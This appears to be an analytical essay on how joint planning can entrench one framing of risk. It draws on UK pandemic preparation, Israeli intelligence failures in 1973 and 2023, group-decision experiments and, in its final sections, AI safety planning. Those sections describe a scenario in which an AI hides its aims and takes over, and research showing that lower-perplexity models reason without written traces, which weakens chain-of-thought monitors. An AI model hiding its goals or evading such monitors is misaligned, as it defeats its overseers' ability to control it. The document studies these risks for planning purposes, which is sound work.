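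In March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. Planners must now consider five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes. They also aim to have equipment, skilled staff and infrastructure that they can adapt to different diseases. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* (2026), the UK Government promised money for vaccines, surveillance and the ability to extend testing to the whole population.

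These changes address the main faults Hallett found, but some of the old reasoning remains. The national worst case is still a respiratory pandemic that makes half the population ill and kills 840,000 people, although the Department of Health and Social Care now states clearly that this scenario assumes no attempt to control the disease. Ministers also say that lessons from the single disease in Pegasus will apply to many others. Officials once said the same of influenza: "ready for flu, ready for anything". The claim is more believable now because Pegasus included containment. A better test would be a surprise exercise with a disease that spreads by a different route.

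### Israel's "conception" in 1973

The British evidence is strongest on how planners chose and spread a scenario. Israel's experience in 1973 is better evidence of how people then interpret warnings.

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had begun to mobilise most of its reserves only that morning. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, traced much of the surprise to a belief that became known as "the conception". It had two premises:

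- Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and disable the Israeli air force on the ground.
- Syria would not launch a major war without Egypt.

Egypt did not have the aircraft, so Israel expected neither country to attack. The first premise came from good intelligence about Egyptian thinking and was probably right at one time. But it became wrong in late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the aircraft.

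The army had based its defences on this picture. Most of its soldiers were reservists, and commanders expected at least 48 hours' warning to call them up, so only a few hundred soldiers held the strongpoints along the Suez Canal. In the spring of 1973, Israel had raised its readiness after reports of a coming attack, although military intelligence thought war unlikely. No war came, and the expensive false alarm increased confidence in the analysts and their premises.

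That autumn, the analysts and their commanders found a way to fit most of the warnings into the conception:

| Warning | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment near the canal | Egypt was holding an exercise |
| Syria massed tanks and guns near the Golan Heights | Syria feared an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle in September |
| King Hussein of Jordan warned on 25 September that Syrian forces were ready to attack | Syria would not attack without Egypt |
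| A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that Egypt's exercise might be cover for war | His superior did not pass on the reports |
| Soviet families suddenly left Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October | Analysts were puzzled, but still rated war unlikely |

Several of these explanations were reasonable on their own. The mistake was to judge each sign separately and then return to the original belief. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 2%, and each of five signs is twice as likely if war is coming. One sign raises the chance to about 4%, which she can dismiss. Five independent signs would raise it to about 40%, enough to justify calling up reserves. The real signs were not fully independent, since an exercise could explain several of them, so the increase would have been smaller. But an analyst who starts again from 2% each time will never reach a high figure, however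 many signs arrive.

Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, and some leaders were further reassured by the absence of warnings from them. They assumed the devices were on, but military intelligence had left them switched off for most of the week before the war.

Siman-Tov put his dissent in writing, but a superior stopped it. The conception survived partly through joint fixation and partly because contrary views did not reach the people making decisions.

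### A similar belief in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli military intelligence had set up a devil's-advocate office after the 1973 war, but the official inquiries described another widely shared mistaken belief.

The Israeli army reported in February 2025 that its commanders and analysts had believed Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting a major war, and that Israel could manage the group with military deterrence and economic incentives. They saw rockets as the main threat and relied on the fence to stop attackers on the ground. They thought a ground attack might come through up to eight places along the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. As in the British risk assessments, planners had imagined the right kind of event but greatly underestimated its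 scale.

Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's attack plan years earlier. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, acknowledged in its own March 2025 inquiry that it had not treated the plan as a real threat. On the night before the attack, officers noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards. They considered innocent explanations, including an exercise, and did not put the border forces on full alert.

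The parallel with 1973 is close, but the army and Shin Bet were investigating themselves. A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later judged several of the army's investigations inadequate. Blaming a shared belief or "groupthink" can also protect individuals. Shin Bet did cite other causes, such as government policies that had allowed Hamas to grow stronger.

### Entrenchment or bad luck

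Investigators study plans that failed, just as groupthink researchers chose fiascoes, but some plans work. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa began in 2013, the UK screened travellers and traced contacts, and none of its three cases infected anyone else. Hallett counts this as a notable success.

A good planner can also choose the wrong scenario. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, told the inquiry that it did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. An invented example shows when it makes sense to concentrate on one. The figures are the percentage of a pandemic's harm that each approach would prevent:

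| Preparation | If influenza comes | If another disease comes |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 0 |
| Everything for influenza | 60 | 15 |
| Most for influenza, some for general testing and isolation | 55 | 45 |

If there is a 70% chance that the next pandemic will be influenza, the single-scenario plan prevents 46.5% of the harm on average, while the mixed plan prevents 52%. Concentrating on influenza is better only if its probability is above about 86%. A planner with good reason to put it at 90% should therefore concentrate on influenza, despite the 10% chance that the pandemic will be something else. If it is, the plan will still prevent more harm than having no plan, unless it makes people slower to see what is happening.

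A wrong scenario is therefore weak evidence that planners were entrenched. How they responded to contrary evidence is a better indicator. Unlucky planners could not reasonably have foreseen the alternative, or had judged that preparing for it would cost too much, and they change course when events contradict them. Entrenched planners receive repeated warnings but keep their conclusion, finding a new explanation for each one. Whether planners had decided in advance what would change their minds is also useful evidence. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested that documents like the 2011 strategy should have an expiry date, which would at least force a review.

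By these standards, Israel in 1973 is a clear case of entrenchment. British planning before 2020 is a fairly clear one, since SARS, MERS and ministers' own request for other scenarios all pointed to the gap. The British response in 2020 fits less well, because ministers dropped the strategy within weeks of the first cases. Building laboratories and training contact tracers took much longer, and on 12 March the UK stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital because it could not test enough of them. By then, much of the harm from the old picture came from the country's earlier failure to build that capacity.

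To measure how often joint planning fixes the wrong picture, researchers would need to collect plans before anyone knows how they will turn out, so that the sample includes plans for crises that go well. They could also run an exercise in which organisations with a detailed plan, a flexible plan or no plan face the same unexpected emergency, and time how long each takes to recognise it. If those with a detailed plan were slowest even after allowing for differences in staff and equipment, the plan would be the likely cause.

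## Which remedies work, and what they cost

A group whose members hide their doubts needs a way to bring those doubts out. This won't help if all the members believe the same wrong thing, because they have no doubts to report. Someone has to give them a reason to reconsider. Most ways of drawing out doubts or getting a group to reconsider take time, which a crisis team may not have.

### Writing down judgements first

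The easiest remedy is to have every member write down a judgement before anyone speaks. This takes a few minutes and records how far opinions differed before people influenced one another. It might have brought out the Columbia engineers' doubts.

But collecting only votes could make the discussion worse. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) explain in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that groups often bargain over their members' first preferences instead of discussing the evidence. In their experiment, the members of one group found that they preferred the same job candidate and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. Members should write down their evidence as well as their answer, so that facts only one person knows are on paper before the discussion starts.

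### Groups chosen to disagree

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four candidates. In most groups the facts formed a hidden profile, so no member's own information showed who was best. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and it had not helped. This time the researchers controlled the preferences with which members entered the discussion:

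| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Preferences differed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Preferences differed, and somebody preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% for groups that agreed, and they discussed the candidate nobody had favoured more. But the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached significance, and about three-quarters of the groups in the second row still failed. Having a member who was right made a larger difference.

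Groups with one dissenter succeeded about as often as groups in which all three members disagreed (44% and 43% of the time). An organiser may therefore need only one person who sincerely holds another view, preferably someone with good evidence for it.

The groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed. A planning committee has time for another 11 minutes of discussion, but the pilots at Kegworth did not.

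### Appointed dissenters and real ones

If nobody disagrees, a group can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the preferred plan. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, one subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debates it with the others. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that both methods led to better recommendations than seeking consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and keep working together. That matters in a crisis, when the people who argued over a plan must carry it out.

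Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than their members did on average, while consensus groups did not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

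These methods also give the discussion a structure, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the benefit. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues separated the role of devil's advocate from the arguments made in it. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant believed she was discussing a compensation case with other people, but the researchers had written the others' messages in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he used the same words in both cases. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

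Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their follow-up, which measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, a real dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate tested: one known to believe what he argued, one known not to, and one whose opinion nobody knew. So the role itself seems to weaken an argument, even when the person playing it is sincere. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

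The two sets of results are compatible. An appointed critic is better than a search for consensus but not as good as a real dissenter. A group that has a real dissenter should let that person speak before appointing a critic.

### The record of Israel's devil's-advocate office

Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate office since the 1973 war, and it has been right on important occasions. In 2006, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that the armed group Hezbollah had such missiles. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* recounts that the devil's advocate had argued that Hezbollah did have them.

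The head of the office was right again in 2023, when he warned four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were papers sent to decision-makers throughout the army and the government, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, but nobody seems to have acted on them.

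By then the office consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. But Hanauer and Connell (2024) doubt in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who were unwilling to be persuaded. Knowing about the danger of a fixed idea did not protect them either. Bar (2024) reports in *7 October* that two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, sent his staff a letter warning that the error of 1973 could happen again.

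Nemeth's results suggest that the warnings failed partly because the officer's job was to disagree, even though he believed what he was arguing. His superiors may also have had some reason to discount the warnings. If an office objects to nearly every assessment, right or wrong, its objections carry almost no information, for the same reason that agreement among people who copy one another carries little. Judging the office fairly would require a count of its false alarms, as well as the two cases that became famous because it was right. The same kind of count would help in assessing Claver's claim, in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, that the Dutch office made intelligence more credible.

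A red team goes further than a devil's advocate by planning as the opponent would. Hallett's inquiry recommended red teams for British emergency planning. Hanauer and Connell argue that Israel could have used one to test whether the attack plan it had captured from Hamas was really beyond the group's abilities. This is reasonable advice, but they present no test of it, and a red team's report can go unread. No senior Israeli leader is known to have asked for a sceptical review of the evidence on Gaza until the early hours of 7 October.

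### Preparing to answer objections

A group may also look for contrary evidence without a dissenter if it expects to need that evidence. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) tested this on groups of three whose members already agreed about a policy. Each group read one-sentence summaries of ten expert articles, five on each side, and could order any of the articles. Half of the groups expected to write an essay justifying their view, while the other half expected a written debate in which they would have to refute objections.

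Among 41 groups of school and college students, those preparing an essay ordered about 1.5 more supporting articles than opposing ones, while those preparing for a debate ordered slightly more opposing articles. But expecting a debate did not make the search more balanced among 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants considering whether Germany should have a professional army. Half of those groups had rated their confidence ten out of ten.

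The researchers suspected that confidence explained the difference, so they varied it in a third experiment with 32 groups. Some members had to list reasons why they were well qualified to judge the question, and others had to list reasons why they would find it hard. This produced average confidence ratings of 8.7 and 7.4. The table shows how many supporting and opposing articles the groups ordered on average:

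| | Expected to justify their view | Expected to refute objections |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately confident | 3.3 supporting, 1.1 opposing | 1.9 supporting, 2.1 opposing |
| Highly confident | 3.0 supporting, 0.8 opposing | 3.0 supporting, 0.9 opposing |

Expecting a debate therefore helps least in the most confident groups, which may need the most help in a crisis. But groups searched in a balanced way when they expected a debate and had also spent a few minutes listing reasons for doubt. Listing doubts did not balance the search in groups that expected only to justify their view.

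Each cell of the table had only eight groups. The experiment also ended once the groups had placed their orders, so nobody read the articles or reconsidered a decision. People who read objections in order to defeat them might end up more certain than before.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Another way to lower confidence is to suppose that the plan has already failed and work backwards to explain how. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem. In 2010, he and his colleagues asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. Lower confidence helps only if it leads people to find real faults, and if the plan is sound, it may just slow them down.

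Intelligence analysts have a version called "What If?", which starts from a surprising event and lists the steps that could lead to it. Hanauer and Connell think that if Israeli analysts had started from a large Hamas attack, they might have listed signs that they later saw. They cite a review by the research institute RAND, which found that American intelligence reports covered a broader range of outcomes when analysts used structured techniques of this kind. Covering more outcomes is useful, but it doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

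The method is also limited by what people can imagine. If British officials had imagined their influenza plan failing, they might well have thought of too few hospital beds or too little vaccine while still assuming the disease would be influenza.

### Checklists

Crisis checklists have the clearest experimental support of these remedies, but they mostly address missed steps rather than inaccurate shared mental models. In a 2013 trial by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-theatre teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps in simulated emergencies when they worked from memory and 6% when they used a checklist. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reports this result and two similar ones. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key steps performed from seven to nine, and on a simulated surgical ward, a written aid cut omissions from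 33% to 10%.

These experiments show that checklists help people remember what to do, but not that they correct a wrong diagnosis. A team that mistakes another problem for an asthma attack and opens the asthma page may treat the wrong problem more thoroughly. A page headed "low oxygen" that listed each possible cause with a quick test for it would be more useful against fixation. Rudolph's fixated doctors had thought of other causes but seldom took the steps that could have ruled out their favoured diagnosis.

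Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019) note in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* that people often fail to use aids such as checklists consistently, even when they are available.

### Newcomers and speaking up

People who join late can notice what a fixated team has missed. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) advises anaesthetists to get a second opinion without biasing the colleague by saying what the team has already concluded. It describes a man having oral surgery with a breathing tube passed through his nose. When his lungs became hard to ventilate, the team blamed a spasm of the airways and never considered that the tube might have kinked. He died from lack of oxygen. A colleague who walked in and heard only that the lungs were hard to ventilate might have checked the tube.

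The advice fits what researchers have seen in nuclear control rooms, but it does not come from a trial. Researchers could easily run one in a simulator by telling some newcomers the team's diagnosis and others only the observations. Newcomers would still need to know which drugs the patient had received. Briefing them takes time, and they may reopen questions that the team had rightly settled.

Training people to speak up is a more popular remedy, but the results are less encouraging than its popularity suggests. In 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists. Some attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then took part in a simulated operation, while the others did the simulation first. The workshop made no significant difference to how they responded when a colleague did something questionable. An hour of instruction probably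 won't overcome years of learning who it is safe to contradict, though a longer course might do more.

Training also can't help if the people in charge dismiss what they hear. The soldiers who watched the Gaza border on camera repeatedly reported that Hamas was rehearsing for an attack. A senior commander threatened one of these soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense", according to Hanauer and Connell. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes findings by the October Council, a group campaigning over the failures of 2023. The council quotes soldiers and officials who say some Israeli personnel are still afraid to raise warnings.

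### Naming somebody to act

A warning can also have no effect because each person assumes it is somebody else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of AI agents all running on the same Anthropic model. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight others, who had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With three of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than with software built by a single agent.

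Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, helped more, but the effect varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. This combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

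In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it, which may explain the gap between teams and single agents. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, 84% of that gap disappeared. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommendation system, where the gaps were smaller.

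These agents faced a trade-off with no correct answer rather than sharing a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard. The results are therefore evidence about responsibility rather than fixation. But there is a similarity to the nuclear crew in which somebody called out an alarm and nobody followed it up. Such a crew might gain more from making one person responsible for following up every alarm than from telling everyone to check one another.

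### Sharing procedures and keeping diagnoses open

Research on team coordination supports agreement among members, but the hidden-profile experiments show the value of disagreement. A team can have some of both if its members agree on who leads, how to report a concern, who may act without asking and how the team will decide. They can still disagree about what explains the emergency until the evidence settles it.

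For example, a patient's oxygen level might start falling in an operating theatre. The lead anaesthetist suspects asthma and treats it. She asks one colleague to check whether the breathing tube is blocked, and another to watch the oxygen level and call out the reading after two minutes. The three may disagree about the cause, but each knows what the others are doing and that the lead decides on treatment.

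This arrangement could also reduce endless switching between diagnoses, the most common failure among Rudolph's doctors. A doctor working alone has to drop one diagnosis to test another. If a colleague tests the alternative, the lead doctor can stay with her first diagnosis long enough to learn whether it is right. A team that takes on too many alternatives will test all of them badly, so it makes sense to choose those that would be most dangerous to miss and any that take only seconds to check.

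Planners have more room for variety than a surgical team does. Before 2020, the four governments of the UK could have agreed on emergency powers, laboratory standards and lines of communication while each tested them against a different disease. Scotland might have rehearsed for a virus spread by touch, and Wales for one carried by mosquitoes. The extra work would have strained departments that were already short of staff.

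### Agreeing on what would change the plan

Keeping a diagnosis open helps only if the team acts on new evidence. People who judge each sign as it comes can always explain it away, so they should decide beforehand which observations will force a change. The anaesthetist might say, "If her oxygen hasn't risen in two minutes, we stop treating asthma and clear the tube." A rule at Three Mile Island could have required the crew to close the backup valve if the pipe stayed hot for ten minutes, whatever they thought the reason was.

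How strong the evidence must be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the current diagnosis is wrong. Changing course needlessly costs K, and failing to change when necessary costs L. Changing is better on average when:

p > K / (K + L)

If missing a necessary change does 99 times as much harm as making a needless one, the team should act once it sees more than a 1% chance that its diagnosis is wrong, even though it still thinks the diagnosis is almost certainly right. It should therefore take easy, reversible precautions at a much lower level of doubt than it would need to change its whole plan. One Israeli battalion commander said that an hour's warning on 7 October would have been enough to get his soldiers into position and alert the local security squads.

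Israel had a list of warning signs agreed in advance, but it failed, according to *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024). Analysts expected Hamas's elite fighters to approach the border through tunnels, where their phones would lose signal, so the most important sign of a raid was the loss of those signals. The night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards came on across Gaza. The region's senior intelligence officer checked the list and found that the fighters' phones were still in range. He told his commander that Hamas was more alert than usual, "but I don't understand why". A few hours later, the fighters crossed above ground, carrying their phones.

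Other signs reached the army that night. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, report at least five, including unusual movements by rocket units, repositioned anti-tank teams and the arrival of Hamas's military chief at an underground shelter. Officials found a separate explanation for each.

The list failed because the people who wrote it shared the assumptions it was supposed to test. They had decided how a raid would begin, and were reassured when they didn't see it begin that way. A better list would include signs proposed by people with different ideas about the attack. It would also trigger an alert after any three unusual events, even if each had an innocent explanation. And it would count confusion as a sign, since an experienced officer who can't explain what he sees has good evidence that his understanding is incomplete.

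Such rules will produce false alarms. Earlier in 2023, the army's Gaza Division sent out special forces and helicopters after a warning, but no attack came. Each false alarm costs money and makes people less patient, as Israel found in the spring of 1973. K should therefore include the chance that people will ignore the next warning.

### How far researchers have tested this division

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement but apparently not the whole. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closest to testing disagreement about the diagnosis. Their groups had a common task and differed only in which answers their members preferred at the start, but they didn't have to treat a patient during the discussion. Srinivasan and colleagues tested clear responsibility, but with AI agents and without varying what the agents believed. Burtscher's study of pairs of anaesthetists and nurses is a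 warning, because pairs with dissimilar mental models did worse the more they monitored each other. These pairs may have differed about how to work together as much as about what was wrong with the patient, and the proposal depends on keeping those two things separate.

A direct test would use simulated emergencies. Half of the teams would rehearse their roles and decision rules beforehand, and half would not. Within each half, some teams would receive a single misleading briefing and others several conflicting ones. Observers would record how long each team took to find the real problem and how often its members got in one another's way. If the proposal is right, rehearsed teams should find the problem faster with conflicting briefings than with a single misleading one, and coordinate almost as well. If members of rehearsed teams with conflicting briefings still obstruct one another, sharing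 procedures is not enough to make disagreement safe during a crisis, and teams would do better to settle on one diagnosis and use agreed signs to decide when to drop it.

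## Could joint AI planning entrench one framing of risk?

AI developers, governments and researchers have begun to prepare together for the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and exceed people at most important work. They could prepare for the wrong danger, as the UK did with influenza, and have less time to recover than the UK had.

A framing of risk is a picture of what the danger is, how it will arrive and which signs will announce it. The worry that joint planning could entrench a wrong framing rests on four premises:

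1. Planners will converge on one framing.
2. That framing will be wrong in ways that matter.
3. Their agreement will make them slower to correct it.
4. The harm from slower correction will exceed the benefit of acting together.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true. Joint planning would then probably do more good than harm, but the risk would still be high enough to justify precautions that take little effort.

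### Four pictures of the danger

The best-known account of a sudden loss of control over AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. A fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation helps build the next until the staff can no longer follow the work. In one ending, an AI that has hidden its aims takes over and kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control.

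Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful applications, and expect regulation, habit and the need for reliability to slow that spread. Their view concerns how fast people put AI to use, so rapid gains in what models can do don't refute it.

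Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and they have less power to object.

A different group worries most about how people will use AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that states could use it to dominate their rivals. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to such dominance.

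| Framing | Signs a planner would watch | Typical preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control | AI doing most AI research; models hiding what they do | Limits on training; ways to halt models |
| Slow spread | How businesses use AI; accidents at work | Rules for each industry; resilience |
| Gradual loss of human influence | People's falling share of income; governments relying less on taxpayers | Protecting people's economic and political power |
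| Misuse and state rivalry | AI-assisted attacks; secret military projects | Security, deterrence and export controls |

These framings can all be partly right, and many people hold more than one. But preparing for one danger can conflict with preparing for another. A government that fears misuse or sudden loss of control might allow only a few approved companies to run powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such restrictions concentrate power and make society more fragile. Anyone who accepts Kulveit's argument has a similar reason to worry. A plan built on the wrong framing could therefore worsen another danger as well as fail to prepare for it.

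### Whether planners are converging

There are signs of convergence, especially among the leading companies. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a slowdown the same month. His later proposals for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) outlines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside the companies.

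Also in September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to carry it out by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors before the end of the year.

Reading the same reports and rehearsing the same scenarios could make planners' views even more alike. About 100 experts wrote the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which gave officials in some 30 countries the same summary of the evidence. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs tabletop exercises based on that scenario. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. Players can learn from such games how hard it is to cooperate during a race, but not whether a race is the main danger, because the game starts with one. Exercise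 Cygnus had the same limitation, since it began after influenza had spread.

Much of this convergence is on procedures. One official may want outside auditors because she fears that terrorists will misuse a model, while another may want them because he fears that the model will escape control. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. The officials can act without agreeing on a framing, at least until they have to decide what the auditors should measure.

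People still disagree in public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Even people who share a fear of losing control of AI can disagree about what would cause it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told TechSpot that Anthropic's concern for its models' welfare was "very dangerous" because teaching models that their welfare matters could make them very hard to control.

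They disagree about timing too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. By contrast, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Larsen and Lifland also helped write *AI 2027*.

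The people who write the plans can share one framing of risk even when there is public disagreement. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, depended too heavily on one "techno-utopian approach". This approach combined faith in transformative technology, an ethics that adds up everyone's welfare, and great weight on people who may live in the far future. They wanted the field to separate the study of catastrophes from those values and to include a wider public. Cremer later wrote that scholars had privately warned the two of them that they could lose funding if they criticised leading figures. If such fears were common, some researchers who seemed to agree with the field's views were withholding dissent.

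Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that people need no theory about the far future to care about a catastrophe that could kill them and everyone they know. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if it counts only benefits to people alive now. These are good replies to the claim that concern about existential risk depends on unusual values, but they don't address the concern about independence. People with different values can still rely on the same few researchers for their picture of how AI could go wrong. If they check that picture with AI models, the models' correlated errors may make their views even less independent.

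### A limit based on predicting text

The most detailed recent attempt to choose a common measure comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the developer's system rewards good results. Perplexity measures the model after pretraining:

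L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = eᴸ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, or log-perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Better predictions lower both numbers.

Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's measure of log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

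Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary on the post also titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

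Perplexity still has advantages. It gives a number, which is harder to dispute than a company's assurance that its model is safe, and it can show progress before anyone knows which new abilities to test for. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code from the company's own software. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Crossing the range Pachocki named would take OpenAI about 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one.

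Perplexity is also linked to the danger that most concerns Pachocki. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI team including Pachocki, found that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of this link. A monitor that reads the written reasoning can detect less if the model doesn't need to write it out.

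### What the number would hide

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the release of OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit, chiefly that it does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models:

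| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Planners who tracked only loss would have missed the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

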